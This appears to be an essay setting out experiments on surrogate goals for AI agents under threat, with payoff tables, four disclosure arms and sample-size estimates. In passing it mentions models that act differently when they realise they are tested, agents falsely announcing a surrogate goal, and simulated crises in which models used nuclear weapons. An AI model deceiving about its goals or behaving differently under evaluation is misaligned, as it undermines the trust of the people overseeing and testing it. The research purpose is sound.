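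The Center on Long-Term Risk wanted better theoretical models first, particularly of how a target could convince a distrustful threatener. One suggestion was a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would let the target prove it has the surrogate goal without revealing how it will respond to a threat. Another open problem was that a target with one surrogate goal has a reason to protect it with a second, and so on. Each new goal has to be a little easier to threaten than the last, so the target could end up giving away far more than it intended.

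Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) proposed giving language models surrogate goals, which Oesterheld and colleagues have since done. It also proposed testing whether models try to keep such goals when they modify themselves or design their successors. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Measurement Research Agenda* lists tendencies worth measuring in models, such as making large threats, escalating conflicts and recommending harsh punishments.

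Oesterheld and colleagues come closest to proposing an experiment on threateners. They suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from the target with each kind of threat. DiGiovanni's planned evaluations are meant to find models that rule out safe Pareto improvements, and don't have threateners choose between targets. They would progress from chat to delegated negotiation, then to richer environments such as MACHIAVELLI (a set of text adventures), Welfare Diplomacy (a variant of the board game Diplomacy) and the simulation Project Kahn.

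The design below combines these proposals and fills in the details. It is not a published protocol, and its numbers are illustrative.

### The game

A threatener and a target play a series of disputes. The principal doesn't play, but the experimenter records the principal's losses separately from the target's score. Each dispute has four steps:

1. The experimenter sets the cost of carrying out each kind of threat and draws an *outside option*, which is what the threatener earns by leaving the target alone. The threatener sees all of these.
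2. The threatener either takes the outside option or makes a default, surrogate or pointless threat, together with a demand.
3. The target sees the threat, the demand, what the threat would cost to carry out and how often the threatener has followed through before. It concedes or refuses.
4. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat or withdraws it. Both see the result.

With Alice and Bob's numbers and a fire that costs 5, the payoffs are as follows, with the threatener's first and the principal's second.

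| Threat | Target concedes | Target refuses, threatener follows through | Target refuses, threatener withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (advertisements) | 60, −60 | −10, −60 | 0, 0 |
| Surrogate (burning money) | 60, −60 | −5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Pointless (cutting up pineapples) | 60, −60 | −5, 0 | 0, 0 |

The target's score equals the principal's payoff, except that a target with the surrogate goal also loses 60 points when the threatener carries out the surrogate threat by burning money. The pointless threat costs the threatener just as much, so a threatener that prefers the surrogate threat to the pointless one must be responding to something other than cost.

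Alice has an outside option because she would otherwise threaten Bob in every dispute, and the experiment couldn't show whether a surrogate goal attracts more threats. Suppose the option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 50. Alice would threaten Bob in 50% of disputes if her best threat were worth 25. If a surrogate goal raised that value to 27.5, she would threaten him in 55% of disputes, and his average loss per dispute would fall from 30 to 16.5. It would fall slightly further, to 15, if she threatened him no more often than before.

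Demands need a benchmark too, because even a threatener whose bargaining style hasn't changed should ask for slightly more when refusals cost it less. Suppose the target gives in to a demand of *x* with probability 1 − *x*/120, which is 50% for a demand of 60. If following through costs *c*, the threatener expects

(1 − *x*/120)*x* − (*x*/120)*c*,

which is highest at *x* = 60 − *c*/2. The best demand is 55 with the advertisements and 57.5 with the fire. DiGiovanni expects a very small increase of this kind. If demands rose by 10, the threatener would be doing something the model doesn't account for, such as exploiting the fact that Bob no longer gets hurt.

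### From a fixed target to negotiation in text

A good first experiment uses a target that follows a fixed rule, so that only the threatener learns and the target's behaviour is known. The experimenter can hold the target's concession rate at 50% for default threats and vary it between 40% and 55% for surrogate threats. A payoff-maximizing threatener should switch to the surrogate threat once the surrogate rate passes 46.2%.

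If the target ignores the threatener's record, the threatener will learn to bluff, because it loses nothing by withdrawing a threat, and a threatener that always bluffs has no reason to prefer the fire. The simplest solution is to make threats binding at first. Later, the target can give in less often to threateners that have backed down before. It should keep a single record for both kinds of threat. With separate records, a threatener with a long-established reputation for running advertisements would have to start again with fires, and might stay with advertisements for that reason alone.

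Next, both agents learn. The experimenter should keep pairing them with new partners, so they can't develop the long-term relationships that the theory excludes. This stage is worth running with two scoring rules for the target, one that counts burnt money as a loss and one that counts only the principal's real losses. The second rule should gradually teach the target to ignore burnt money, and would show how soon threateners notice this change and what they do next.

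A final experiment could have language models negotiate in text, starting from the 101 scenarios in the 2026 experiment. The experimenter would keep the background but delete the ready-made threats, and another model would play the threatener and write its own. Both sides would write freely but choose their final actions from a menu, so that nobody has to infer whether a message was a concession. Someone would still have to classify the threats, since a model might threaten both targets at once or be too vague about which one it is threatening.

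The next experiment would add delegation. One model would represent Bob and instruct another to negotiate for him, and Alice's side would do the same. The experimenter could then test Kovarik's worry about the merchant and the bandits by comparing the instructions Bob's representative writes when it expects fires with those it writes when it expects advertisements.

People could play the threatener as well. The Center on Long-Term Risk wanted to extend existing experiments on threats between people to interactions between people and AI systems, and to find out when people believe an artificial agent's commitments. It cites a 2017 experiment by Quek in which people went to war much more often when commitments weren't enforceable. With human threateners, the experimenter could use small amounts of real money, so that burning it costs something.

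### What the threatener knows

Baumann discusses surrogate goals that are genuine but disbelieved, kept secret, or faked. These cases suggest four experimental arms, which independently vary whether the target has a surrogate goal and whether the threatener has been told that it does.

| Arm | Target has the goal | Threatener hears that it does | Predicted choice | Threatener expects per threat | Principal expects per threat |
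|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate goal | No | No | Advertisements | 25 | −60 |
| Disclosed | Yes | Yes | Fire | 27.5 | −30 |
| Undisclosed | Yes | No | Advertisements, unless it happens to try a fire | 25 | −60 |
| Falsely announced | No | Yes | Fire at first, then advertisements | −5, then 25 | 0, then −60 |

The disclosed and falsely announced arms should look identical at first, then diverge at a speed that depends on how much the threatener trusts the announcement. Suppose Alice is initially 99% sure that the goal is real, considers only her next threat, and knows that an agent with a real goal gives in to half of her fires. Each refusal halves the odds that the goal is real. After four refusals in a row she is 86% sure, below the 92% she needs, and she goes back to the advertisements. Even if the goal is real, her first four threats will all be refused one time in 16. If she starts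 out only 95% sure, she goes back after a single refusal, so she abandons half of all genuine surrogate goals after her first attempt.

A good experiment would vary the evidence threateners get about the target's surrogate goal, as well as what the target announces. Some threateners would get only a statement, others would also see the target's past responses, and others could test a copy of the target. A zero-knowledge proof that the target has the surrogate goal would not be enough, because a threatener also needs to know how often the target gives in.

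A fifth arm varies what it costs to carry out the threats. If setting the fire costs the threatener 5 and the target gives in equally often to both threats, threateners should choose the advertisements when those cost less than 5, as they do for Carol, and the fire when the advertisements cost more. If threateners choose the fire equally often however much the advertisements cost, they are probably responding to the wording of the announcement rather than to their own interests. The experimenter can run this arm twice, once with the target knowing the costs and once with only the threatener knowing them, as in Baumann's model. The costs should include damage to the threatener's reputation and the reactions of third parties as well as money, as they do in that model.

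Reputation could also give a threatener a reason not to respect the surrogate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research page summarizes a 2026 post that lists signaling aggressiveness among the reasons an agent might opt out of safe Pareto improvements. Alice might run the more expensive advertisements because they would frighten her next target more than a fire would. To test this, the experimenter could let future targets watch some of the disputes.

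### Threateners the target has never met

A threatener and a target that train together might develop a convention, such as treating a fire as a signal that means "this time you give in". The results would then look excellent until either was paired with an agent it hadn't trained with. The final tests should therefore use threateners that had no part in the target's training, such as learning agents from different training runs and with different algorithms, or language models from other developers.

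*Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, 2024) tested six language models against copies of themselves and each other. Even the most powerful models sometimes lost to weaker opponents, so a target that does well against strong threateners could still do badly against weak ones.

Some of the unfamiliar threateners should be simple programs. One would calculate the most profitable threat exactly, to show what a perfectly informed threatener would do to this target. Another would ignore the surrogate goal, as an incompetent threatener might, to check that the target still responds normally to default threats. A third would benefit from the harm itself.

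Experimenters should also vary the surrogate. If the target has only encountered threats to burn banknotes, the test could include a threat to smash an expensive sculpture that the threatener owns. The target should respond only if its surrogate goal covers this, which they should decide in advance.

### What to measure

The main outcome is the share of threats aimed at the surrogate, but this share alone is weak evidence of whether anyone benefits. The experimenter should also record both concession rates, the number of threats, the size of the demands, the harm the principal suffers, and each side's payoff compared with the arm without a surrogate goal. Harm and payoffs should be averaged per dispute, because an average per threat would hide the damage if a surrogate goal made each threat less harmful but tripled the number of threats.

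| Claim | Pattern that would support it | Pattern that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The target treats both threats alike | Concession rates match to within the allowance at every size of demand | The target gives in to surrogate threats less often than the allowance permits |
| Threateners aim at the surrogate | Most threats are surrogate threats in the disclosed arm, and few are in the arm without the goal | Threateners keep making default threats that earn them less |
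| They do so because of the target's disposition | Surrogate threats continue in the disclosed arm and die out in the falsely announced one | Both arms end up with the same share, or pointless threats become common too |
| The principal gains | The principal's total loss per dispute falls | More threats or larger demands cancel out the saving |
| The threatener loses nothing | The threatener earns at least as much as without the surrogate goal | The threatener earns less, for example because the target has become tougher |

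A surrogate goal can make the principal better off and the threatener worse off. It then works as a defence but isn't a safe Pareto improvement, and threateners have a reason to resist it.

To measure extraction as Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, the experimenter could let one group of threateners make only default threats and another only surrogate threats, then compare what each group obtains. If the target gives in to half of all demands for 60 in both groups, each group should obtain an average of 30 per threat before costs. This measure works even when there is no obvious way to match individual threats. But the averages can be equal even when the target responds differently to the two kinds of threat. A target that gives in to half of all default demands for 60 and three-quarters of all surrogate demands for 40 loses an average of 30 per threat either way. Comparing the concession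 rates for each size of demand would reveal the difference.

The same data would help test DiGiovanni's two conditions on demands, which are easier to check in an experiment than in a real negotiation because the experimenter can save a copy of the agent and also run the situation that didn't arise. To test participation independence, the experimenter changes whether the other side really takes part and checks whether the agent's demands change. To test foreknowledge independence, the experimenter changes what the agent believes about the other side's participation before it decides on its demands. The four arms vary these two things for the threatener. The target needs a separate test, in which one copy expects fires, another expects advertisements, and both then face the same advertising threats.

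### How many trials?

The number of trials depends mostly on how small a difference the experiment has to detect. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists), comparing two concession rates near 50% takes about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *d*² ≈ 3.9/*d*²

trials in each arm, where *d* is the difference between the rates.

| Question | Difference to detect | Threats needed per arm |
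|---|---|---|
| Does the target give in less often to the fire, if the fire costs 9? | 0.7 points | About 75,000 |
| The same, if the fire costs 5? | 3.8 points | About 2,600 |
| Does the threatener earn more, if the fire costs 9? | 0.5 per threat | About 76,000 |
| The same, if the fire costs 5? | 2.5 per threat | About 2,900 |
| Do more threateners choose the surrogate? | 50% against 89% | About 20 |
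| Does the principal lose less per threat? | 30 against 60 | About 12 |

A dozen threats per arm could show that the surrogate goal helps Bob, but it takes thousands to find out whether Alice is any worse off. A small study could easily report that a surrogate goal "works" without having tested whether it leaves Alice no worse off, as a safe Pareto improvement requires.

The experimenter has to show that any shortfall is smaller than Alice would tolerate, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that. If the two rates are in fact equal, the same 75,000 trials per arm give an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval excludes a shortfall of 0.7 percentage points.

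The 2026 experiment took 20 answers for each of its 101 scenarios, or 2,020 for each kind of threat. Taking 26 per scenario would raise that total to about 2,600, and taking about 740 would raise it to 75,000. The experiment might also need more scenarios, because Oesterheld and colleagues treat theirs as a random sample from a larger population. If the true gap between the two rates varied from scenario to scenario with a typical spread of 3 points, detecting an average gap of 0.7 points would take at least 135 scenarios, however many answers the researchers collected for each.

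When both agents learn, the sample size that matters is the number of training runs, as it was the number of scenarios before. A million disputes between one pair of agents measure that pair's behavior precisely but reveal almost nothing about how another pair would behave. If concession rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, detecting a gap of 0.7 points would take about 270 runs per arm, and detecting a gap of 3.8 points would take about 10. Ten runs per arm is realistic for small agents, so it seems sensible to start with the cheaper fire, which should produce the larger gap.

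Sampling isn't always necessary. A small neural network that picks between conceding and refusing computes a probability for each, and the experimenter can read these probabilities directly. The same is true of a language model with public weights that answers without reasoning first. For models that reason before they answer, the only practical method is to collect many answers.

### Threats that don't fit the game

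Some default threats have no obvious surrogate. Suppose Alice threatens to forward an embarrassing email, which takes her no effort or resources. Setting a fire can't be easier than that, so the target would need a surrogate that is just as effortless, such as writing down the arbitrary string of characters in Yudkowsky's example. Even then, Alice would have no reason to prefer it. The experiment should include some effortless threats, because they may be common in practice and the theory gives the least reason to expect deflection there.

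One could also test Baumann's suggestion of giving the agent a surrogate goal of preventing an outcome that is good by the principal's original standards. Alice might then threaten to give 5 to Bob's favourite charity. If the agent refused and Alice carried out the threat, Bob would be pleased. Baumann thinks this version is particularly brittle, and a language model might well mistake the threat for a generous offer.

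A third party can change which threat Alice prefers. If the advertisements would also hurt Bob's supplier, the supplier might plead with the agent to give in. Suppose this raises the concession rate for advertisements from 50% to 55% and leaves the rate for fires unchanged. Alice then expects 28.5 from threatening the advertisements, and she would do better by threatening a fire only if setting it cost her less than 3. An experiment could add a supplier who can pay towards a settlement, then check whether threateners seek out disputes in which the default threat would also hurt a third party. It should also record the third party's losses, since an improvement for Alice and Bob might be bad for someone else.

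The target may also have responses that fit only one of the threats, such as a positive advertising campaign. An exact equivalent may not matter much to Alice, though, because she cares about what she gets and what she spends. The target could respond to the fire in any way that gives her the same prospects. In such disputes, it would make sense to compare how much threateners extract and spend instead of matching each response to a counterpart.

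### What toy results can show about stronger agents

An experiment like this would be open to the objections in *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, a post about testing cooperation between AI agents. It argues that simple games are too unlike real situations, and that complex ones make it hard to distinguish cooperation from general reasoning ability. Models also respond to irrelevant framing, may recognise classic games from their training data, and may act differently when they realise they are being tested. If an agent is bad at pursuing its goals, its apparent cooperation may just be incompetence.

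A threatener that doesn't threaten a fire when doing so would be profitable may have rejected the surrogate goal, or it may not have calculated the payoff. To tell which, the experimenter can ask it afterwards to calculate what each threat was worth, and compare its choices with those of the program that always picks the most profitable threat. The post's claim that models aren't very strategic rests on a 2024 paper, and models have improved a lot since then.

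*Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* favors studying individual properties of agents, such as how credibly they communicate or how readily they use coercion. But it accepts that simulations can be useful for testing whether agents with known properties behave as predicted. To use the game above this way, the experimenter would first measure the target's two concession rates, use them to calculate where threateners should switch, and write down the prediction before any threatener plays.

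Realistic settings create further problems. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises, apparently Payne's, in which 95% of games involved tactical nuclear weapons. The models formed largely accurate opinions of each other, for example describing GPT-5.2 as a systematic bluffer. Such opinions could affect how a threatener responds when a target announces a surrogate goal. The experimenter should also check first that targets sometimes give in and sometimes refuse. If they always refuse, as in Payne's games, matching concession rates would be trivial.

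Simulated money is another weakness, since a model that burns it loses nothing it needs. Threateners could instead have a budget of computing time that they need for a later task, and lose some of it whenever they carry out a threat. This loss would affect the task, but it might still deter a model less than losing money deters a real threatener.

The Center on Long-Term Risk argued for experimenting with current systems anyway, because parts of today's methods may still be used in more advanced AI and, even if they aren't, the work prepares researchers to study later systems. DiGiovanni is also unsure how well evidence from current models will transfer, but expects repeated rounds of evaluation to be useful in the long run.

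If a threatener found a way to exploit the target, a stronger one could presumably find it too, so such failures matter even in a toy game. Success is harder to interpret, because a more capable threatener would be better both at calculating that it gains by choosing the fire and at noticing that Bob would gain by lying about the surrogate goal. Running the same game on several generations of models would show which effect is growing faster. If newer models switched to the fire closer to the predicted threshold when they could verify the goal, but increasingly ignored announcements they couldn't verify, the most useful next step would be to work on verification.
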